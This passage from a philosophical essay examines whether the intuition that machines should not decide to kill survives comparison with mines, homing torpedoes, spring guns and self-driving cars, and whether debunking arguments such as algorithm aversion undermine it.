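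People may also accept some of these weapons because no human could choose the targets. Phalanx is used on automatic when there are too many threats for an operator to handle. Radio works badly under water, so it is hard for a person to oversee an underwater weapon's choice of targets, as Sparrow observes. But a pilot could have killed the commander, and a soldier could watch a stretch of ground and set off a mine by hand. If this is why people accept automatic defences, they may still dislike leaving the decision to a machine but think it better than losing the ship.

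The table compares these differences. The top row uses polls and experiments for the drone, but for the other weapons it relies mostly on what states use, ban and protest about, which is weaker evidence than asking people.

| What might make a weapon acceptable | Anti-personnel mine | Homing torpedo | Harpy | Phalanx or Patriot on automatic | The drone | Weapons it misplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
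| *Do people seem to accept it?* | Mostly no | Yes | Mostly yes | Yes | Mostly no | |
| It searches for machines | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| It defends | Usually | No | No | Yes | No | Mine, torpedo, Harpy |
| A human has picked the target | No | Usually | Only the type | No | Only a description | Harpy, air defences |
| It has limits of area and time | Only of area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drone |
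| It has a simple trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Mine |
| No human could choose instead | No | Sometimes | No | Often | No | Harpy |

Only the distinction between targeting machines and targeting people sorts all five columns correctly. It would also fit the fairly favourable ratings that Jungherr and colleagues found for a defence system that destroys "enemy units" by itself. But sorting by whether the trigger is simple works almost as well. It misplaces only the mine, and people may condemn mines for the separate reason that they kill so many civilians.

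Comparing two more weapons would help separate these explanations. One is a mine with a simple trigger that kills people directly, but is laid on a sealed frontier that only soldiers can reach and disarms itself after a week. The other is the improved Harpy, which has a complex trigger but searches for radars. People who care about what the weapon searches for should object to the mine and accept the Harpy, while people who care about machines making judgments should do the reverse. A survey could describe both weapons and hold the number of deaths constant.

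Some lawyers doubt that such comparisons can settle much. Crootof (2018), in *Limits of Analogy*, argued that states need new law for autonomous weapons and cannot simply apply rules designed for other things. That may be right about law, but a person who accepts the torpedo and rejects the drone still needs a reason for treating them differently, even if the reason is that the drone is unlike anything before it.

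### Condemning mines as well

One consistent position is to object to every device that kills without a human choosing the victim. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines may look like a precedent for this position. Representatives of 122 countries signed it in Ottawa that December, and its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep such mines.

The treaty's stated reasons are different, though. Its preamble, as given in UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, a United Nations copy of the text, says that mines kill or maim hundreds of people a week, "mostly innocent and defenceless civilians and especially children". It adds that mines hold back reconstruction, keep refugees from going home and do harm for years after armies lay them. It appeals to the rules against unnecessary suffering and against attacks that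 do not distinguish civilians from combatants. It also cites the call for a ban as evidence of the public conscience, but does not explain what troubled people's consciences. The preamble does not include the objection that nobody decided to kill the victim.

The treaty's definition comes closer to the intuition. It covers mines designed to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person", so it leaves out a mine that a watching soldier sets off. But it also leaves out mines that vehicles set off, even though no person chooses which tank crew they kill. This limit fits the treaty's stated aim of protecting civilians, who are much more likely to walk over a mine than to drive a tank over one.

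Landmines still cause a lot of harm. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the figure includes victims of other explosives left behind by wars, and at least 84% of the victims were civilians.

Another of Sparrow's reasons for condemning mines is more closely related to the intuition. When an army uses anti-personnel mines, he wrote in 2007, nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed, and it is "mere accident" that these particular civilians died. He thought this showed a profound disrespect for individual lives. In the same article, he held that missiles which pursue a target after launch raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. CAPTOR is hard to classify on this view, because it launches a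 homing torpedo but, like an anti-personnel mine, kills whoever happens to come along. Sparrow also conceded that people are quick to hold whoever uses weapons of mass destruction responsible for every death, partly because the user should have known that civilians would die. The same seems true of someone who lays mines near a village.

Several European governments have recently decided that the disadvantages of the landmine ban are too great. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last being Poland's on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine could not withdraw,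 because a country at war cannot leave the treaty. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Global Rift counts 162 remaining members.

All five neighbours of Russia cited their security. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("from dispensable to necessary"), a study by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, attributes Finland's decision to several causes, above all a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics after the war in Ukraine, but also political changes in Finland and the United States.

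In its notice of withdrawal, which the UN circulated as *Poland* (2025), Poland expresses "deep regret" and insists that its values have not changed. It says it is withdrawing because enemies might exploit the imbalance created by its "legal and moral restraint". Governments have diplomatic reasons to write like this, but someone would also write like this to explain setting aside an objection that still counts.

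The withdrawals show how demanding it is to condemn mines for the sake of consistency. Suppose Poland laid mines only on fenced and marked ground along its border, kept civilians out and cleared the ground when the danger passed. Most of the reasons for the treaty would then apply much less. A person who objects to mines because nobody chooses the victim would still have to say that Poland should not lay them, even if the only people at risk were invading soldiers.

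Finland plans to buy one million anti-personnel mines for €100 million. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) contrasts this purchase with Finland's push for global control of AI. Whether Finland can fairly be accused of inconsistency depends on the same distinction. If it worries about AI because nobody can predict what AI will do, it can consistently buy mines, which are predictable. But if it thinks no device should decide who dies, buying mines contradicts that view.

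### Spring guns

Courts dealt with killing by device long before robots existed. English landowners used spring guns, which fire when someone touches a wire or opens a door, against poachers and thieves, and for a while judges let them. *Johnson v. Patterson*, an American case of 1840, describes an English decision of 1820 about a man who was gathering nuts in a wood where the owner had hidden nine or ten spring guns. The man stepped on a wire and was wounded. The court found for the owner because the man had known there were guns in the wood, although it accepted that the owner could not lawfully have shot him in person.

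Parliament made spring guns illegal in May 1827, except inside a home at night, according to North Herts Museum's *Man traps and spring guns at Burymead*. The next year, in *Bird v Holbrook*, a court decided the case of a man shot by a spring gun after he climbed into a walled garden to fetch a stray peafowl. The owner had lost valuable flowers and roots to thieves and had set up the gun without warning anyone. Mr Justice Burrough sided with the injured man because "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly."

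In the best-known American case, Edward and Bertha Briney responded to ten years of break-ins at their unoccupied Iowa farmhouse by tying a shotgun to a bed and running a wire from its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height, then lowered it towards the legs at Bertha's suggestion. In July 1967 Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and destroyed much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the verdict in *Katko v. Briney* (1971).

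The court reasoned that the law values human safety above property, so the Brineys could not lawfully have shot a thief to save their fruit jars. It quoted with approval the rule that an owner may not do by "a mechanical device" what he could not do in person. The trial judge had told the jury that setting such a gun could be justified if the intruder was committing a violent felony or endangering someone's life.

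This objection to killing by device differs from the one in the intuition. The judges treated the gun as a way for its owner to shoot someone, and asked whether he would have been entitled to shoot. If he would have been, the rule gives no reason to condemn the device. Applied to the drone, the rule favours the officer, because the pilot could lawfully have fired at the commander and so, on this reasoning, could do it through the software. The rule condemns weapons that kill people whom no human could have justified killing, such as a child who steps on a mine.

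The Iowa court's ruling also implies that the owner decided to shoot. The court quoted an earlier judgment that an injury from a spring gun is no more justified than if the owner had "held the gun and fired it." Sparrow would call this treating the device as a tool. The approach is easiest to accept when the trigger is a wire, because the owner knows exactly what will set it off. Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, asked what the Briney case implies for security robots, which may be harder to treat as the owner's tools.

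Unlike its owner, a spring gun cannot recognise who is at the door. The Iowa court mentioned a Virginia policeman killed by a spring gun when he opened the unlocked door of a shoe-repair shop, and a boy who died at a chili stand. Iowa now makes it a crime to set any spring gun that can seriously injure a person (Iowa Code, *Spring guns and traps*, 2017). The law contains no exception for violent intruders. Like the mine treaty, it bans the device outright, regardless of who is hurt. Lawmakers can have good practical reasons for a flat ban even if they see nothing wrong with a gun that shoots only murderers.

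### Giving up the intuition

The other way to be consistent is to accept the torpedo and the automatic gun, and to conclude that the drone's strike on the commander was no worse. Someone who takes this view can still object to autonomous weapons that hit the wrong people and to mines near villages, but not to that strike.

The argument at the beginning shows at most that people must give up one of their views, which need not be the intuition. Many people once thought submarine warfare deeply unethical, as Sparrow and his interviewer discussed. As late as 1922, an American magazine was covering a debate about banning submarines. People may accept homing torpedoes today because they have had a century to get used to submarines, and not because they have thought about who chooses the victims. Sparrow pointed out that opinion can also harden, as it did against poison gas. If acceptance is mostly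 habit, the torpedo is weak evidence against the intuition, and someone who is surer that the drone is wrong than that the torpedo is acceptable could reasonably begin to doubt the torpedo.

Critics have another comparison that does not depend on old weapons. Dombrovszki argues that nearly every objection to autonomous weapons would also condemn self-driving cars:

1. Autonomous weapons may malfunction or fall to hackers, may misjudge what is in front of them, and may kill with nobody to blame.
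2. All of this is true of self-driving cars.
3. Hardly anyone thinks these are reasons to ban self-driving cars.
4. So they are not reasons to ban autonomous weapons either.

On malfunctions, he points out that a hacked car could drive into a crowd. On judgment, he doubts that recognising a uniformed soldier is harder than driving through a city, where a car has to follow a police officer's hand signals and predict which drivers will break the rules. On blame, he observes that philosophers treat the lack of a culprit in a car accident as a problem to solve, but many treat it in war as grounds for a ban.

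The comparison works best for blame. It is weaker for malfunctions, because Dombrovszki assumes that autonomous weapons would operate only in militarised zones, where their failures would harm only combatants. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was outside such a zone. The comparison is also weaker for judgment, because people in traffic mostly want others to see them and know what they will do, while fighters hide. Dombrovszki concedes that this is generally true in battle, but replies that everyone there has an interest in a clear distinction between soldiers and civilians, which is not the case for insurgents who dress as civilians.

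People may also be more consistent about cars than he supposes. Bigman and Gray's participants objected to programs making life-and-death decisions in cars too. Someone who shares that objection can still welcome self-driving cars, because human error causes more than 90% of road accidents and safer cars would save many lives.

The drone that killed the commander did what its makers intended, whereas a car that kills someone has usually failed to work as intended. So even if Dombrovszki is right about all three objections, none of them was a reason to object to that strike.

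## Can the intuition be explained away?

Someone who finds no difference between the drone and the homing torpedo can drop the intuition or condemn the torpedo as well, and consistency does not tell her which. A debunking argument is meant to settle this by showing that the intuition comes from something unconnected with its truth:

1. People judge that a machine should not decide to kill because of some cause, such as a bias against computers.
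2. That cause would produce the judgment whether or not it was true.
3. So the judgment is unjustified, unless something else supports it.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out this form and explains what each step requires. Every belief has causes, so finding one does not discredit the belief. A belief formed by tossing a coin is unjustified because the toss has no connection with the answer. Kahane calls such causes "off track". An off-track cause undermines a belief only if it explains the belief so fully that it leaves no role for good reasons. Its presence somewhere in the belief's history is not enough. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this is no reason to doubt relativity.

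Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief lacks support, not that it is false. A critic who debunked the intuition would still need another argument to show that the program's strike on the commander was no worse than the pilot's. Debunking arguments can also target the opposite intuition. For example, a drone manufacturer who sees nothing wrong with the program's strike has a financial interest in that view.

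### Trolleys and footbridges

The best-known debunking argument in recent ethics concerns a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think it is right to throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. Most also think it is wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one and save five. Philosophers spent decades looking for a principle that would justify both judgments.

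In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) argued that there is probably no such principle. He cited brain scans by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues, which suggested that people react more emotionally to killing someone at close quarters. His explanation was that our ancestors could only hurt one another by hitting, pushing, strangling and the like, so humans evolved a strong reaction to that kind of violence but none to throwing switches. He argued that it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other was not. Singer is a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do, and he concluded that it would be right to push the stranger.

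The explanation that people recoil from violence at close quarters doesn't carry over to autonomous weapons. If it did, a bayonet would disturb people more than a drone strike, and a drone strike would disturb them equally whether a pilot or a program decided to carry it out.

Greene has another argument that fits better. As Dale and Gawronski describe it in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, he thinks people facing unfamiliar moral problems should rely more on judgments about consequences and less on judgments that an act is wrong in itself. Quick moral reactions have to come from evolution, culture or experience, and none of these could have prepared people for something entirely new.

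Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity, and the strike on the commander shows why the notion is hard to apply. An autonomous weapon seems unfamiliar, and its recognition software is new, but people have long known about traps, and about officials who apply a rule to a person without looking at him. If the intuition is a reaction to what the strike has in common with these, it is not a reaction to anything unfamiliar. Greene's argument also depends on his theory that judgments about consequences come from slow reasoning and the opposing judgments from quick emotion. According to Dale and Gawronski, many cognitive scientists reject that theory.

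To debunk the intuition, then, a critic needs a cause that affects people's judgment of the program's strike but not of the pilot's.

### A bias against algorithms

One possible explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human over an algorithm even when the algorithm does as well or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied this tendency in forecasting, where statistical formulas usually beat people. It cites a review of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which formulas outperformed people by 10% on average.

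In one experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and used real applications to predict how well past students had done. Some first saw the results of 15 forecasts made by themselves, by a statistical model or by both. Others saw none. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. The model was more accurate than the participants, but those who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Four more experiments, one with over 1,000 people, supported the same conclusion.

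Dietvorst and colleagues think that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake. A driver who chooses a bad detour will shrug it off, but if her satnav suggested it, she may stop trusting the satnav.

This finding doesn't explain the intuition very well. The participants became more averse after seeing the model make mistakes, whereas most people who object to autonomous weapons have never seen one in use. News of a drone killing the wrong people might strengthen an objection they already had.

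Later research has also made algorithm aversion look less general. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), by the same three researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice on numerical questions when they thought it came from an algorithm. The same year, Noah Castelo and his colleagues found that people trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective. If people distrust a targeting program because they think that choosing whom to kill takes human judgment, their distrust is close to being the intuition itself and is hardly a separate cause of it.

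The finding about modifying forecasts suggests a test in which the officer can delay the program's strike by a minute or two but cannot change its target. This small amount of control should make the strike noticeably more acceptable to people who object because of ordinary algorithm aversion, but it should make no difference to people who object because nobody decided that this man should die.

A more basic difficulty is that a preference is a bias only if it fails to meet some standard. Dietvorst's participants wanted to earn money, but they chose the forecaster who would earn them less. When the pilot and the program would both kill the commander and nobody else, a person who prefers the pilot does not accept a worse outcome. Her preference is a bias only if outcomes are all that matter, which she denies. People in the drone survey who chose the pilot even when he was substantially riskier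 are easier to accuse of bias, though some may have knowingly accepted the extra danger to the villagers.

### Dislike of the new

People may object to autonomous weapons just because they are new. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council forbade Christians to use the crossbow against one another, calling it "hateful to God". *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026), a study of American attitudes to different weapons, mentions this ban as an early example of hostility to a weapon. Hardly anyone now thinks a crossbow is worse than a sword. If the intuition about machines is a similar reaction, it should fade as people get used to them.

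The intuition has not obviously faded. A majority of Americans objected to autonomous weapons in both Carpenter's 2013 survey and the 2026 ARI poll. The questions were different, so the two results don't measure a trend, but Americans became much more familiar with drones and AI in the years between. Few of them have lived with autonomous weapons, however, and a critic could say that we don't yet know whether the intuition would last if they did.

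Novelty is also a poor predictor of which weapons people dislike. Poison gas is more than a century old, and people still abhor it. Cyber attacks are newer than any other weapon that Allison and colleagues asked about, but respondents liked them at least as much as ordinary bombs and missiles.

If dislike of new things caused the intuition, the intuition would be a good candidate for debunking. Caution about a new weapon makes sense while nobody knows how it will fail, but that uncertainty is no reason to condemn a strike that went exactly as planned. The weak point in this argument is its claim that dislike of new things causes the intuition.

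### Malfunctions that the story rules out

People may also still imagine that the machine will go wrong after a researcher tells them it won't. Many respondents in the drone surveys probably did not believe the stated risks. A person who objects for this reason is applying a sound principle, that armies should not use weapons likely to kill bystanders, to a weapon that is unlikely to kill them, so correcting her belief about the weapon should end her objection.

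Fear can persist even after the belief behind it has been corrected, though. A visitor to a tall tower may know that its glass floor will hold her and still be unable to step onto it. The intuition might work the same way. People who accept that the program is safe might still feel that something terrible is about to happen, and mistake that feeling for a moral judgment. This would explain why even people who estimated that the two drones were equally accurate still leaned towards the pilot.

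One way to test the glass-floor explanation is to ask people about a strike that is already over, when nothing more can go wrong. Bigman and Gray's participants still objected to the computer making such decisions after its strike had succeeded. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because participants rated whether the computer should make decisions *like* this one and may have been thinking about future strikes.

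Fear of malfunction also misleads people only in imaginary cases. Real autonomous weapons do malfunction, so it is reasonable to fear that they will. If a critic showed that the intuition comes from imagined malfunctions, this would undermine people's judgment about the commander, but not their opposition to the weapons that armies have now.

### Fixed reactions to kinds of weapon

People might react to the type of weapon more than to what it does. Allison and colleagues tested this in January 2023 with an online survey of 1,046 American adults. In the scenario, Japan was fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and the US was considering a strike on a factory that built weapons for enemy warships. The researchers randomly varied whose factory it was, the type of weapon used in the strike, the chance of destroying the factory, and whether the attack would kill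 "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval) and picked one from each pair. Because the strikes' details varied independently, Allison and colleagues could estimate how much each detail changed approval while the others stayed the same.

| Change to the strike | Change in approval |
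|---|---|
| Cyber attack instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 (may be chance) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

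Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence on support, and 71% of respondents said the number of casualties was very important to them. But switching from conventional to chemical weapons lowered approval more than raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount". And 76% chose a non-nuclear strike with a moderate chance of success over a nuclear strike with a better chance.

The survey did not include autonomous weapons, which Allison and colleagues leave to future research. It shows that the type of weapon can matter a great deal to people even when deaths and success are held constant. Autonomous weapons might provoke a similar reaction, and researchers could test this by adding them to the survey.

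Even then, the reaction might not be a mistake. Allison and colleagues think that a word like "nuclear" works as a mental shortcut to moral associations, and some of these are accurate. A nuclear bomb can poison people long after the attack, which a description that mentions only "some" deaths leaves out. Respondents may also not have believed the description. Raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered approval by 0.72 for a conventional strike but only 0.30 for a nuclear one, perhaps because people assumed that a nuclear strike would kill huge numbers regardless of the description. Approval of nuclear strikes was also already so low that it had little room to fall. Fear of retaliation seems less likely to explain the reaction, since about 87% expected China to hit back after a conventional attack and nearly as many expected it to after a chemical one.

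Taboos against poison gas and nuclear weapons also have a history of use, treaties and protest behind them. Autonomous weapons had almost no such history when Carpenter ran her survey in May 2013, a month after campaigners launched Stop Killer Robots, yet a majority of respondents opposed them. If people were using a mental shortcut, they had learned it elsewhere, perhaps from films about robots.

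### Is disgust a guide?

Even if the intuition is a gut reaction that nobody can defend, people should not necessarily ignore it. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, wrote about human cloning in the 1990s that repugnance can be the "emotional expression of deep wisdom". He thought that when very many people find something repugnant, they are probably right, even if none of them can say why.

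Weijers (2020), in *"Just wrong", "disgusting", "grotesque"*, considers what policymakers should do when the public is disgusted by a technology that might save lives. His main case is the Policy Analysis Market, which an American defence research agency planned in 2003. Traders would have bet on events in world politics, and the prices would have shown how likely they thought each event was. A presentation of the plan gave the assassination of Yasser Arafat as an example. Senators called the idea "grotesque" and "disgusting", and the government cancelled it within days. Weijers thinks the market might have helped prevent terrorist attacks for about $1 million, roughly the cost of putting one more spy in the field.

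Against Kass, Weijers points out that the wording of a question can change people's moral intuitions. Suppose 600 people need rescuing. An ordinary mission will save 200 of them, while an untested technology, such as fully autonomous drones, has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Weijers expects most people to prefer the ordinary mission. But he expects most to prefer the drones if the same plans are described by how many people will die, because people's preferences changed in this way when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described plans for fighting a disease both ways. He also mentions that Kass found licking an ice cream cone in public shameful and called it "doglike feeding".

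Weijers treats public disgust as a warning that a technology needs a moral investigation. If the disgust rests on a factual mistake, he thinks officials should correct it and go ahead with the technology. If people are sure the technology is wrong but discussion turns up no reason, he thinks officials can ignore them. He takes disgust most seriously when people can support it with plausible facts and a moral claim that fits their other moral beliefs.

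That test is easy to pass. Suppose someone argues that machines should not decide to kill, and that this machine did. Her argument is valid, its factual premise is true, and her moral claim may fit with everything else she believes. So the test can detect confusion, but not a bias that has shaped her moral beliefs from the start.

Failing the test would not prove much either. As Kahane observes, reasons run out at some point in ethics, and people then have to rely on intuition. Nobody can give much of a further reason for believing that pain is bad, but officials would be foolish to ignore the belief for that reason. Kass is right that a judgment can be sound even if the person who makes it can't defend it, but he is wrong to treat widespread disgust as good evidence that a judgment is sound, since whole societies have been disgusted by interracial marriage.

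### How much else would have to go?

Debunking arguments can undermine more than the people who use them want. If an intuition is suspect because it is emotional and ignores consequences, so are the intuitions that soldiers may not shoot prisoners to free their guards for the front, and that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. Singer is prepared to give up many judgments of this kind, but most defenders of autonomous weapons are not, because they want the machines to obey the law of war, which forbids killing prisoners however useful it would be.

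Kraaijeveld applies a narrower debunking argument to machines. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, people threw rocks at self-driving vans near Phoenix and slashed their tyres. Kraaijeveld draws on the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's view that anger evolved because punishment had useful effects, such as deterring others. If so, the feeling that wrongdoers deserve punishment regardless of its effects is no evidence that they do. This would weaken the intuition about autonomous weapons if it came from a wish to punish someone, but the experiments provide little evidence that it does. The argument is also hard to limit to punishment, because evolution selects every disposition for its effects. The same reasoning would also cast doubt on any feeling that an act matters apart from its effects.

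Kahane thinks the problem goes further, because evolution explains people's belief that pain is bad and their concern for their own survival at least as well as it explains their reluctance to push strangers off bridges. If an evolutionary explanation removes the support for a belief, such explanations remove the support for nearly all beliefs about value, including the belief that armies should minimise civilian deaths.

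Singer tries to stop the argument before it gets that far by saying that the judgment that five deaths are worse than one is a rational intuition, not a product of evolution, since caring about strangers gave no evolutionary advantage. Kahane replies that even if this is correct, it achieves little, because concern for everyone looks like an extension of the concern for relatives and friends that evolution favoured, so doubts about one should carry over to the other. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* calls Singer's later version of this strategy, developed with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, "unstable in both directions", because whatever protects his utilitarianism would also protect common-sense morality.

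A critic could leave evolution out and argue that people are responding to something morally irrelevant when they care whether a human or a machine made the decision. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, shows the problem with this move by posing a dilemma for Greene and Singer. If they rely on the fact that an intuition is emotional or evolved, their argument is unconvincing. If they rely on the claim that it responds to something morally irrelevant, their conclusion depends entirely on that claim and the brain scans add nothing. Likewise, experiments can show that people care whether a machine decided, but it takes a moral argument to show that they shouldn't.

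Some debunking arguments still work despite these replies. If a person objects to the program's strike only because she is still picturing a missile hitting a school, her objection loses its support, and accepting this does not require giving up the rule against killing prisoners.

### A bias alongside a good reason

A person may distrust computers and also have a good reason to think that computers should not decide to kill. Noticing her distrust does not make the reason any worse, though she should check how much of her confidence came from each. Similarly, a juror may dislike a defendant's face and also have seen his fingerprints on the knife. Her dislike is not evidence of his guilt, but her belief that he is guilty is justified as long as the fingerprints would have convinced her anyway.

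Researchers could estimate the effect of distrust by asking the same people whether a program should choose the drone's route to the target area. Someone who merely dislikes leaving things to computers should object to that too. If people objected more to the program choosing the target, the difference would need another explanation. Jungherr and colleagues' survey suggests there is one, because people were more willing to let AI find supply routes than to let it kill.

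Critics may reply that the good reasons are rationalisations, produced because people already had the intuition. Kahane takes this possibility seriously. If a philosopher works out a principle to fit an intuition, the principle cannot defend the intuition against debunking, because the principle had no other support.

Several arguments in this debate are open to that objection. Sparrow set out to "uncover, explicate, and defend the intuition", and Skerker and colleagues proposed their contract between combatants mainly to explain why people find the weapons grotesque. But the principle Sparrow borrowed from Nagel was about Vietnam, so its support has nothing to do with robots. Sparrow's further claim that a machine's attack violates the principle is still open to suspicion.

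### When revulsion makes an act disrespectful

Sparrow has another reply that would make the cause of the intuition almost irrelevant. In *Robots and Respect*, he argues that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses disrespect. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but soldiers must still observe existing conventions. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats him "like vermin". If they do, sending one has that meaning by convention, and an officer who does so shows disrespect.

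He also uses this argument to answer the objection that the commander dies from the same missile in both strikes. If the autonomous drone is only a tool, as critics say, then the officer's weapon is the whole drone, not just the missile. Her way of killing the commander is therefore different from the pilot's, and people may regard it as an insult even though the explosion is identical.

Debunking arguments have little force against a convention. In some countries it is rude to touch a stranger with the left hand. The rule may have begun with hygiene or superstition, but a visitor who knowingly ignores it is still being rude. Kahane makes a related point when he says that debunking arguments presuppose moral truths that do not depend on people's attitudes, since otherwise it makes no sense to ask whether those attitudes are accurate. If public revulsion helps to make the strike disrespectful,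 then the judgment that it is disrespectful is true partly because of people's attitudes.

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that the convention counts for much. Following a society's customs is one way to respect its members, but treating them as people whose lives matter is more basic and usually comes first. A rescuer should pull a stranger out of a burning car with both hands, even if doing so breaks her society's customs. Or suppose an enemy believes that copper contaminates the soul and asks not to be shot with bullets that contain it. An army has some reason to use other bullets if they work equally well, but a stronger reason to use copper ones if they would end the war sooner and with much less suffering. If the enemy asked to be killed only by soldiers of their own race, the army would have no reason to comply.

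By this reasoning, public revulsion is too weak to rule out a weapon that would save many civilians. But the machine's strike on the commander would save nobody that the pilot's would not, so nothing outweighs even a weak reason against using the machine. Sparrow's argument may therefore work best in the case where people find the intuition hardest to defend.

The argument still works only if there is a convention that such weapons insult their victims. Sparrow relied on Carpenter's survey, but people can oppose a weapon without regarding it as an insult to its victims. In the Ipsos poll, only about 40% of all respondents both opposed the weapons and said that the weapons would cross a moral line. Most of the Americans whom Rosendorf and colleagues asked about dignity saw no difference between the two kinds of death. It is also unclear whose convention should count if the commander's own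 society does not regard the weapon as an insult.

Conventions change, too, and Sparrow accepts that public revulsion may wear off as the weapons become familiar. If it did, an officer who launched the same drone at another commander fifty years from now would, on this argument, show him no disrespect.
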